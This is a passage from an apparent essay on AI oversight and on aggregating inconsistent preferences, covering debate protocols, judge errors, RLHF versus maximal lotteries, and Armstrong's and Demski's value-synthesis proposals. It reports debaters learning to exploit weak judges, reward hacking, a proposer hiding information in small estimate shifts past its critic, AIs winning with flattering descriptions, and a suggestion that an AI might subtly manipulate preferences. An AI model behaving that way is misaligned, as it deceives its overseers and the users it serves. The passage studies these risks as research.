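*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems. The critic either shows that the proposer's argument is too unstable, which wins the debate at once, or picks a subclaim at random and continues there. In the drug example, a proposer who is lying about the majority must be lying about at least a quarter of the studies it lists as supporting the claim, so the critic has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a lie. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels,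 there are 970,299 questions at the bottom, but each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so about 300 runs are enough to find it 99% of the time. Honesty is also the best strategy for each AI on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 theorem gives a guarantee only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can take substantially fewer steps if it treats human judgement as a black box, as in all the theorems here. Such a protocol can use a person's answers to questions, but not any pattern in how those answers are related. Debates that take substantially fewer steps, or that work for less stable arguments, would therefore have to assume something about how people judge.

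### When the judge is systematically wrong

All these theorems treat the human's answers to the simplest questions as the standard of truth. Random errors in those answers do little harm, but training an AI to win debates rewards it for steering them towards questions that the judge systematically gets wrong.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving looks for a protocol that tolerates some of these errors. He again considers a procedure M that consults a human oracle H. If H is systematically wrong about some question, M can be safe only if it reaches its conclusion through other questions. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement. He would rather start with a procedure that works for an error-free human, then assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.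 He hopes known errors can be handled in other ways.

He then lets the critic choose any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, the critic can replace the human's answer with whatever it likes. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives every such choice.

If the human's mistakes would make a false claim look true, the critic can select the questions she gets wrong and restore the correct answers. If her mistakes would make a true claim look false, the proposer needs an argument that works despite them. An argument that works under the worst set of errors the critic can choose will also work under her actual errors, because the critic could have chosen that set.

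Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can rewrite 10 answers. The proposer claims that the street outside flat B is quiet at night, and cites the majority answer to 99 of the questions as evidence. If 66 of the 99 answers favour the claim, the critic would have to reverse 17 of them, so the claim survives. If only 55 favour it, reversing 6 is enough, and the proposer loses even if the street is quiet. The rule therefore tolerates scattered errors when the evidence is spread over many questions and no particular answer is essential.

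It doesn't tolerate errors about a narrow subject. A commenter on the post imagines replacing the human with an oracle that can say whether any given computer program will ever stop running. The debate is about one program, and the proposer can't prove the answer without the oracle. If the critic sees the question before choosing which answers to rewrite, it can choose every answer relevant to that program, because these are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Similarly, questions about three particular flats are a tiny fraction of what anyone might ask Ana, so even a very small ε could let the critic rewrite all her answers about them. We could measure ε only over questions about these flats, but that would require the much stronger assumption that she is rarely wrong about them.

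Irving himself raises another problem, with the choice of distribution. A person might be wrong about 1% of the questions she meets in ordinary life, but trained debaters don't ask ordinary questions. If half of their debates end on questions from that 1%, she will be wrong half the time, even though the assumption about her is true. Developers can observe which questions the debates end on and measure ε over those instead, but they would then have to assume that she is rarely wrong about questions selected by AIs that benefit from her mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in research done by AI, where optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

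Errors with a common cause are also hard to handle. If Ana misjudges street noise because she has only visited during the day, that mistake affects every answer that relies on her visits. The margin of 17 answers then offers little protection, because the mistake can reverse far more than 17. A forum version of the same paper, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, warns that existing debate protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

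A list of all the questions the critic wants to rewrite would be far too long, so Irving suggests that developers freeze a copy of the critic after it has seen the main question. They would ask this copy about each further question, resetting it every time, and test it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The frozen copy would have to work out in advance which answers to reject, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how much of the guarantee remains when the AIs have limited computing power.

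Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggests comparing people's answers with those of larger teams that have more time and expertise. The other suggestion is to increase ε until the AI stops making progress on its tasks, and then reduce it a little. That would show how much error the AI can guard against while still making progress, which is unrelated to how much error there is. The comparison with larger teams makes sense for street noise. But if Ana changes her mind about daylight after a week's thought, we need a normative assumption to say that her first answer was the error.

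### Experiments with human and model judges

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from judges who couldn't see the relevant text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read and the judges could not. Both human and model judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one of two answers and the judge asks questions. The human judges were more accurate than the model judges. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive results come from tests of this kind, where withholding the text creates an artificial handicap. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also compared debate with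 a judge who answers without help. Debate didn't consistently do better when nothing was hidden from the judge.

A larger recent test used human judges and hid nothing from them. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, about half of whom started with a correct general view of the topic and half with a false one. Each participant chose a statement before the arguments and again afterward. The study did not impose beliefs on the model judges discussed below.

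| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Humans, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of humans, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Human judges improved by a statistically significant amount under debate, but their final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% they would get by guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that condition, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The group also started below 50%, so we would expect its score to rise even if everyone had guessed again at random. Weighted voting produced a more convincing result. Letting people discuss the question after the debate brought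 no further improvement.

The models started with much more knowledge than the humans, so they had less to gain, and Carro and colleagues note that some may have been too similar in ability to the debaters. That can't explain why Gemma, a small model, fell below 50%. The experiment also tested panels of seven model judges that discussed a debate after reading it. When all were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Identical judges can therefore reinforce a shared error, as copies of Ana would in HCH. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that varied juries could reduce the risk that dishonest debaters exploit judges' systematic errors.

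Results from trained debaters may matter more than these tests of untrained ones, since the 2018 proposal is about AIs that have learned to play the game well. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) with the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing the task properly. The study compared debate with ordinary training that used a model as judge. But Carro and colleagues also report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics with a weak model as judge, the answers became more accurate but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success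 rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but success fell in every game as the AI became stronger.

### What the winning answer means for Ana

In all of these experiments, an answer key determined which side was right. Some of Ana's questions also have correct answers. For example, two AIs could usefully debate how long the journey from flat B takes, and she could check the timetable. But there may be no correct answer about which flat she should have, even if one AI wins that debate.

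In their holiday example, Irving and colleagues say that if a person can rank pairs of destinations, a two-turn debate finds the best one, since the second AI can beat any other opening answer. With Ana as judge, the second AI can beat every opening answer. It answers A with C, B with A and C with B, and wins 80%, 70% and 60% of the time respectively. The first AI does best to open with C, which loses least often, so optimal play gives a definite answer, even though C would lose 60% of debates. If both AIs had to name a flat at the same time, neither could rely on always naming C, because the other would name B.

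The later theorems define the correct answer as whatever M would output given her answers, and this definition does apply to her. If M queries her once to choose between B and C, she picks B 60% of the time. This lies between one third and two thirds, so there is no correct answer and the theorem guarantees nothing. If M queries her 101 times and takes the majority, the correct answer is B, assuming her answers are independent. If M instead queried her about how much each flat's rent, journey and daylight matter to her, it might output a different flat. Debate is an efficient way to find out what M would output, but whoever writes M has already made a normative assumption about which of her answers count.

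Even an AI that tells no lies can influence Ana's verdict. Holland and colleagues analyse a proposer in the 2023 protocol that uses its estimates to convey something besides its answer. It shifts each estimate by less than the judge's tolerance, so it can still win, but the extra information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of steps. They suggest that the critic should also look for small deviations that persist over many steps. In a debate about a fact, the verdict can still be correct despite this slant. If the question is which flat Ana should have, a steady emphasis on rent could decide the verdict without the AI saying anything the critic could call false. A jury wouldn't help much either, because checking the rent wouldn't tell other people how much she cares about daylight.

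Irving's rule is still useful to her. Suppose we add the windowless room, which she likes less than any of the flats, and treat the six possible comparisons as equally likely questions. If she has a true ranking, at least one of her six majority answers must be wrong, so ε is at least 1/6 and the critic may rewrite at least one answer. The room loses three comparisons, and one loss is enough to show that it isn't her best option, so the AI can still conclude that it should not rent her the room even if the critic rewrites two of them. The AI can't conclude that any particular flat is her best option, even without rewrites, because her answers put another flat above each one.

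## Pairwise comparisons that need not be consistent

For every flat the AI could rent for Ana, her answers rank another one higher. An alignment criterion can allow for this inconsistency and still determine what the AI should do, as long as it can require the AI to choose at random. It assumes only that Ana can say which of two outputs is better, whether they are flats, chatbot replies or whole plans, and that she gives each answer with some fixed probability. The AI counts as aligned if there is no alternative that she would pick over its choice more than half the time. This criterion comes from voting theory, and researchers now use it to train language models.

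### A lottery that beats or ties every alternative

Say that one option beats another if Ana picks it more than half the time. Voting theorists call an option that beats all the others a Condorcet winner. If Ana's answers had one, the AI could simply choose it, but each of her flats loses to another. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed looking for a winner among lotteries instead. A lottery w gives each option a a probability w(a). It is a von Neumann winner if

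Σₐ w(a)·P(a over b) ≥ 1/2 for every option b

where P(a over b) is the probability that she picks a over b, and 1/2 if the two are the same option. A lottery that passes this test against every single option also passes it against every other lottery, because the result against a lottery is an average of results against single options. Voting theorists had been studying the same object since the 1960s under the name of maximal lottery.

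The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that a finite set of options always has such a lottery. Imagine a game in which two AIs each write down a lottery over the flats. Someone draws one flat from each lottery, and the AI whose flat Ana picks wins. The theorem applies because one AI's gain is the other's loss, and it means that an AI that reveals its lottery first can secure the same average result as one that goes second. The second AI can always win half the time by copying the lottery it sees. The first can therefore also secure half, so some lottery wins at least half the time whatever the other AI writes.

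The argument requires only that Ana's probabilities are fixed and that P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to 1, so it doesn't matter which option she sees first. She doesn't need to have a ranking of the options, and her errors can be systematic to any degree.

When three options form a cycle, the von Neumann winner is a lottery that picks each option with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Ana prefers A to B by 70 to 30, a margin of 40 points. Her margin is 20 points for B over C and 60 for C over A. The lottery therefore picks A with probability 20/120 = 1/6, B with probability 60/120 = 1/2, and C with probability 40/120 = 1/3. To check this, the table compares the lottery with each flat. Each cell is the chance of drawing a flat times the chance that Ana prefers it to the rival.

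| Rival | Lottery draws A | Lottery draws B | Lottery draws C | Lottery wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.083 | 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.150 | 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.267 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/6 × 0.7 = 0.117 | 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.250 | 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.133 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.033 | 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167 | 0.5 |

The lottery is most likely to pick B, even though C has the biggest victory, because C's victory over A makes C a strong rival and B is the only flat that beats C. If we add the windowless room, which Ana likes less than any flat, the lottery gives it a probability of zero and the flats' probabilities stay the same.

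### A reward model fitted to the same answers

The usual method of training language models on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of responses, fit a reward model that gives each response a single number, and train the language model to score highly. The fit normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

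For two options, this formula is the same as the one for noisy rationality, so no set of rewards can reproduce Ana's circular preferences. The fitting procedure still returns the closest match it can find.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every option, the fitted rewards rank options by their Borda score, the average probability of winning against the other options in the data. This is because the best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted average.

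If Ana compares each pair of flats equally often, A wins 45% of its comparisons on average, B wins 45% and C wins 60%. The best fit gives A and B the same reward and C about 0.41 more. The model then predicts that she picks A over B 50% of the time, C over A 60% and C over B 60%. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and the last also reverses her preference. An AI that maximises this reward always rents C, although Ana picks B over C in 60% of cases.

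In practice, developers also penalise the AI for straying from its original behaviour. If it originally chose flats at random, its chance of renting a flat becomes proportional to exp(k·r), where k grows as the penalty shrinks. It rents C 43% of the time with k = 1 and 97% with k = 10.

The ranking also depends on how often Ana compares each pair. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* points out that it can differ from the plain Borda count when some pairs come up more often than others. B overtakes C once Ana compares B with C more than two and a half times as often as either of the other pairs. The von Neumann winner depends only on her percentages, so it doesn't change. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace the percentages with the majority answer. The fitted model then ranks options by the number of others they beat. Each of Ana's flats beats one other,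 so all three get the same reward.

Adding copies of an option can also change what the reward model recommends. Suppose the building that contains flat B has three identical flats, and Ana compares every pair of the five equally often. A now wins 57.5% of its comparisons on average, C wins 50% and each copy of B wins 47.5%, so the reward model recommends A, even though Ana's preferences have not changed. The von Neumann winner divides B's probability of one half among the three copies and leaves the probabilities of A and C unchanged. This matters for language models, which can write the same answer in many ways.

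Adding a near-copy of an option can still change the lottery's probabilities. If a fourth flat is just like B but has fresh paint, and Ana prefers it to B 51% of the time, B's entire one-half probability moves to the painted flat. That seems harmless here because the two flats together still have a probability of one half. For reward models, Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many similar alternatives, but someone has to define how similar two responses are.

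The two methods often agree on real data. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that in 77.66% of a collection of preference matrices, the von Neumann winner gave a positive probability to the option with the highest Borda score. By this loose test, the methods also agree about Ana, since the von Neumann winner gives C a probability of 1/3.

A real reward model can do worse than the Borda score because it computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so it can't set each response's score independently. Improving the fit for one pair may worsen the fit for another. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and others that such a model can give the lower of two scores to the response that everyone prefers. The proof covers rewards that are linear in fixed features of the response, and later work extended it to richer models.

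### Training an AI towards the lottery

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the winning lottery for three flats. A language model can write more responses than anyone could list, so it has to approximate the lottery by trial and error.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this. The AI produces several outputs, a person or a model compares them, and the reward for each output is the share of the others that it beats. The AI then makes the more successful outputs more likely and repeats the process. This method needs no reward model. It also needs no second AI, because the game is symmetric and one player can take both sides.

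Suppose an AI starts by proposing Ana's flats equally often. If a flat compared with itself counts as half a win, C wins 57% of the time and the others 47%, so the AI proposes C more. Once C is common, B wins most often, so the AI moves towards B. That shift favours A, and then C again. The AI may never settle, but the average of all its policies approaches the lottery that picks A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Swamy and colleagues proved this convergence for any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero.

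An average over past policies is awkward for large language models, because someone has to store all the old versions. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, had already designed an algorithm whose latest policy converges by itself. It works roughly as follows:

1. A preference model learns to predict the probability that a person picks one response over another. Unlike a reward model, it reads both responses together, so it can represent a circle.
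2. The AI writes a response to a prompt, and a blend of the AI and its original version writes another.
3. The AI's reward is the predicted chance that its response wins, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour.
4. The AI adjusts its policy to earn more reward, and the process starts again.

After T steps of an idealised version, the distance between the AI's policy and its target, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps, and halving τ quadruples that number. The target is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, so it isn't quite the von Neumann winner. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to that lottery, but more steps are then needed to guarantee the same distance from the target.

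Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The best version of their algorithm won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained by RLHF. A model trained only against itself won 48.9%, and one trained only against its original version won 14.8%. They warn that this doesn't show that their approach is better, because the RLHF model learned from a reward model and theirs from a preference model, and the two may have differed in quality. The best version also beat every other model in the comparison, so there was a Condorcet winner and no need for a lottery, and the experiment didn't test how the approach handles circular preferences.

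Swamy and colleagues tested circular preferences, though not with language models. In one experiment, they combined three simulated populations. Each had consistent preferences over three options, but their combined preferences were circular. Their method found the correct lottery over the options almost exactly, whatever the sizes of the populations, while training with a reward model typically led to a single option. They also invented a circular preference over the positions of a simulated four-legged robot. Every position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice in front of it, and within a slice the outer edge was better, so no position was best. Over the course of training, the robot traced full circles around the origin.

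When a true reward function did exist, the method matched or outperformed the reward model. After the experimenters reversed some answers at random, it still matched the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others, presumably because a reward model averages out some of the noise. So dropping the assumption of a reward function can worsen performance when the assumption is true and the answers are noisy.

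Later work has mostly improved the algorithms or applied them more widely. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives another method whose latest policy converges, and does so at a geometric rate if the preferences meet a certain condition. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts the approach to image generators.

### One inconsistent person or many consistent ones

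Most of this research is about groups, and a group can have circular preferences even if nobody in it does. Suppose three people rank three flats from best to worst. The first person's ranking is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and its von Neumann winner gives each flat a probability of 1/3.

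It is often impossible to tell from pooled comparisons which kind of circle they contain. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Everyone might be inconsistent in the same way, or everyone might have a fixed ranking, with 80% of people divided equally among the three rankings above and 20% divided equally among the three reversed ones. If each person answers only one question, the data look the same in both cases. Asking each person all three questions several times would tell them apart. If the three percentages in a circle add up to more than 200, as Ana's do, fixed rankings alone can't explain them, because no mixture of rankings can produce such a total.

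The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If consistent people disagree, an AI that serves them one at a time can avoid the circle by asking each person what she wants and giving it to her. It needs a lottery only for something they all have to share, such as the default behaviour of a chatbot that knows nothing about its user. Ana's circle is in her own comparisons, so it remains even if the AI serves only her.

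For shared decisions, the case for a lottery is fairly strong. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose majority preferences over three responses form a cycle. If one type makes up 32.3% of the population and each of the others 33.8%, the lottery gives two responses a probability of 33.8% and the third 32.3%. A reward model always picks the same response, and a tiny change in the population changes which one it picks. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for these lotteries on similar grounds. The lotteries need only pairwise comparisons, choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and spread probability over several options when people disagree.

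### How much utility comparisons can lose

If everyone in a population has a utility function, we can also measure how much utility people lose when an AI learns only from comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the chosen policy. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of what was possible. In the paper's model, each person has her own utilities between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))).

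They proved that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

however many people answer. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. For RLHF without a penalty, which amounts to choosing the option with the highest Borda score, they could guarantee only the square of it. The true worst case for RLHF lies between the two figures in the table, and for large β it is at least about β, or twice that of the lottery.

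| β | Maximal lottery, and the best any rule can do | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 10, and suppose that one person in 11 gets a utility of 1 from output X and 0 from any other output. The other ten get 0 from X and 0.02 from any other output. The one person nearly always picks X, while the ten pick it about 45% of the time, so X wins half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two of the other outputs also split evenly. The data therefore doesn't distinguish X from the other outputs, even though X has an average utility of about 0.091 and each of the others has about 0.018.

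A short proof shows that the lottery never does worse than this. Gölz and colleagues show that when β is 10, an option with average utility u beats one with average utility v at most 0.5 + 2.5u − 0.5v of the time. The lottery wins at least half the time against every option, including the one with the highest average utility. If u is the lottery's average utility and v is the highest available, then 2.5u − 0.5v can't be negative, so v is at most five times u.

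The lottery's advantage grows when the AI has to stay close to its original behaviour. The lottery keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy that stays equally close, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. This happens when most comparisons involve an output that the original AI almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rest badly, so the AI has to choose among outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately. If the pairs to compare are chosen in certain skewed ways, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, even for a fixed β.

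Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked language model may be much less useful on average than one ranked lower.

None of these theorems applies to Ana. Someone who chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula behaves as if she drew a ranking at random before each comparison, and so does a mixture of such people, but no mixture of rankings fits Ana's percentages. Because she has no utility function, we can't measure a loss of utility for her, and the only remaining guarantee is about winning comparisons.

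### Whether a lottery is an answer for one person

Ana wants one flat, and she might reasonably object to an AI choosing it at random. The guarantee holds only before the draw. Suppose she sees which flat she got and can then name another, as the second AI in a two-turn debate can. That AI could beat A 80% of the time, B 70% and C 60%. Averaged over the lottery's probabilities, she would want to swap 68% of the time. If the AI had always rented C, she would want to swap only 60% of the time. By this test, the reward model gives her a better answer than the von Neumann winner.

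The two tests differ in whether the rival is named before or after the draw. Naming it before the draw suits an AI that makes many similar choices, such as where Ana should have lunch. An AI that always picked the same place would do worse than one that always picked the place that beats it, but no fixed alternative could do better than the lottery. Someone who signs one lease and has to live with the result has more reason to care about the test that names the rival after the draw. We can't tell from a person's comparisons which test is right, so choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

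The AI could use the lottery more modestly, to judge how much Ana's answers settle. Halpern and colleagues note that when preferences are circular, the spread of the lottery reflects the unresolved disagreement. If nearly all the probability falls on one flat, the AI can rent it. If the probability is spread over three, the AI could tell Ana so and ask her to think again, which again raises the question of how to do that without steering her.

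The result also depends on which options are on the list. With all three flats available, A has the lowest probability. If someone else rents C, A beats B and its probability rises from 1/6 to 1, even though Ana's opinion of A and B hasn't changed. Similarly, B becomes certain if A goes, and C becomes certain if B goes. A defender of the lottery can reply that the problem comes from Ana's preferences. Whichever flat a rule picks from the three loses to another, so any rule that follows her majority when only two flats are left must change its answer when the third flat is removed in some cases. That is true, but it gives a landlord or an AI who draws up the list some control over where she lives.

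An output can also win comparisons without being good. A fourth flat that Ana picked over each of the others 51% of the time would get a probability of 1, as if she picked it every time. If all the flats on the list were damp, the lottery would choose among damp flats and still be a von Neumann winner. When the outputs are texts that the AI writes, it can win by describing a flat so attractively that Ana picks it over more honest descriptions of better flats. Under the criterion, that AI is aligned as long as she keeps picking its texts.

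## Building a standard out of contradictory and uncertain answers

The lottery uses Ana's comparisons unchanged, so it can't distinguish a considered answer from one produced by a flattering description. An AI could instead use her answers as evidence for a standard by which some of them were mistakes. Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem that behaviour alone can't determine a person's values, proposed in 2019 to merge a person's contradictory preferences into one utility function. In 2020, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed that an AI treat every answer, and every rule for interpreting answers, as open to correction.

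### Preferences about one thing at a time

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference belongs to a person's mental model and compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Someone who avoids a dark alley, for example, imagines two walks home that differ only in the risk of a mugging. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it. When choosing a flat, Ana might have partial preferences for lower rent, a shorter journey and more daylight. These are consistent with each other and conflict only because no flat is best in all three respects.

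The theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to mental models, which are facts about the inside of a person's head. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these models as the person's preferences is a normative assumption that nothing forces us to make. Symbol grounding, or working out what a brain state represents, is still a problem. Armstrong would test whether a brain state represents daylight, for example, by checking whether it predicts how much daylight there is. A contrived enough combination of brain states could appear to predict almost anything, so the test also needs a limit on how complicated the combination may be.

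At any moment, Ana has only one or two such models in mind. The definition therefore includes the models she would form if someone asked her a brief hypothetical question, such as "What if A and B cost the same?" Armstrong calls these questions one-step hypotheticals. They have to be short because a question can create a preference that wasn't there before, and a long description or argument is more likely to do so. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven or a world with conscious plants, where people's ordinary concepts may not apply.

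Christiano's proposals let a person think for far longer, and Armstrong worries that the person's values would drift. But short questions also exclude useful thinking. In the HCH example, Ana escaped her circle by doing a calculation with several steps. Armstrong's procedure could recover some of that thinking, because it corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs. In his example, someone wants to date a person because they expect to become happy and respected as a result. If that expectation is wrong, the AI counts happiness and respect as their preferences and steers them away from the date. Similarly, if Ana prefers A only because she thinks it will leave her better off, the AI can count being better off as her preference instead. If she simply hates paying rent, the AI has no belief to correct.

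### Merging the preferences

The AI now has a large collection of partial preferences, most of which Ana has never expressed. Armstrong sketches a way to turn them into a utility function:

1. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all situations. A fear of muggings might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere, but it says nothing about daylight.
2. Put the results on a common scale and multiply each by its weight.
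3. Adjust the weights using preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous".
4. Add everything up.

Preferences about preferences can conflict, and people can have further preferences about them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes sorting preferences by level, working down from the top, and updating the procedure after each level. Each preference may adjust only those below it, because otherwise "I want a simple moral system", which is itself a simple preference, could keep increasing its own weight. But a higher-level preference doesn't always outweigh a lower-level one. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

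Suppose flat A costs 900 euros a month and the other two cost 1,000. Flat B is 20 minutes from Ana's work and the other two are 40 minutes away. Flat C gets three hours of sun a day and the other two get one. The AI finds weights of 0.3 for rent, 0.3 for the journey and 0.4 for daylight. Each flat is best in one respect and tied for worst in the other two, so its score is the weight of its advantage times the size of that advantage on the common scale.

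One designer measures each advantage against the differences among these three flats, so every advantage counts as 1. Another measures it against the differences across the whole city, where rents vary by 1,000 euros, journeys by 50 minutes and sunlight by ten hours. The advantages in rent, journey and sunlight then count as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. A third designer uses the first scale but increases the weight of rent by half because Ana wants to be more careful with money.

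| Designer's choice | A | B | C | Flat the AI rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale based on the three flats | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | C |
| Scale based on the whole city | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 | B |
| Three flats, plus Ana's wish to be careful with money | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |

All three designers remove the circle, but each chooses a different flat. Armstrong leaves open whether to set the scale by a general principle or by the trade-offs in a person's own mental models. Using Ana's own trade-offs would respect her more, but they may be circular too. Another of Armstrong's examples, the preference "I want to have consistent preferences", wouldn't determine which answer the AI should give up either.

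Armstrong also separates preferences about the world from preferences about oneself, such as wanting to understand black holes personally rather than wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks preferences about oneself are more fragile and might need a rule that gives most weight to whichever is least satisfied. The Future of Life Institute notes, in its introduction to the podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), that people have to build the assumptions, definitions and synthesis process into the AI.

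### Whether an adequate result is enough

Armstrong accepts that designers have many such choices and hopes they won't matter much. He wants the utility function to be adequate rather than elegant, and warns that searching for elegance could sacrifice preferences people really have. He chose a utility function because it tends to stay stable when an AI modifies itself and is easy to transfer from one system to another.

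This defence works well for Ana. The windowless room costs twice as much as flat B and has less light. If the journey from the room is no shorter, B scores higher under any positive weights and any sensible scale. The designers agree that the room is worse than B and disagree only about three flats that would all be acceptable.

Armstrong makes a similar argument for an AI that can only approximate the ideal utility function. People can easily see that ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful would conflict with most of what they want, so a very intelligent AI should see this too and avoid it. A commenter objected that if a separate procedure produces the utility function, the AI's intelligence can't correct mistakes in that procedure. Armstrong replied that the AI would have the definition of the ideal result and would try to approximate it. The argument therefore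 depends on getting the AI to aim at the ideal result rather than at whatever function it has computed so far.

It also covers only the failures that people would recognise. Another commenter values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any. In such a case, the AI could fail badly without anyone being able to point to the mistake. The commenter asked how standard machine learning could extend his preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and thought the problem was part of working out what people's concepts refer to.

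People may also reject the result. If an AI tells Ana "This is what you really prefer", she may well answer "No", and Armstrong thinks almost everyone has some tendency to reject values a machine has computed for them. He suggests involving people in constructing the utility function. If we were confident the function was safe, he adds, we might even want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A commenter replied that people who found out would trust the AI less. Manipulating Ana would also mean that her agreement was no longer evidence that the function was right.

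One reader went further, arguing that once we choose a procedure and a model of the human, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. Armstrong himself speaks of constructing the utility function rather than discovering it. But he wants designers to check it against a few standards of their own, and perhaps to have someone act as a last judge before the AI uses it, so his criterion depends partly on what the designers consider a disaster.

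### Learning from feedback that may always be wrong

Armstrong's procedure has a fixed starting method, which a person's preferences may then modify in specified ways. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski looks for a system that could correct its starting method too. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should".

Demski's main example is language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, the known rules have exceptions, and native speakers make mistakes and sometimes misjudge a sentence. Usage, rules and judgements are all evidence of what is correct, but none of them defines it. Children still learn correct English from these speakers, and some come to use it better than their teachers. Demski wants an AI to learn what it should do in a similar way, without assuming that the norms it learns came from people maximising some set of values.

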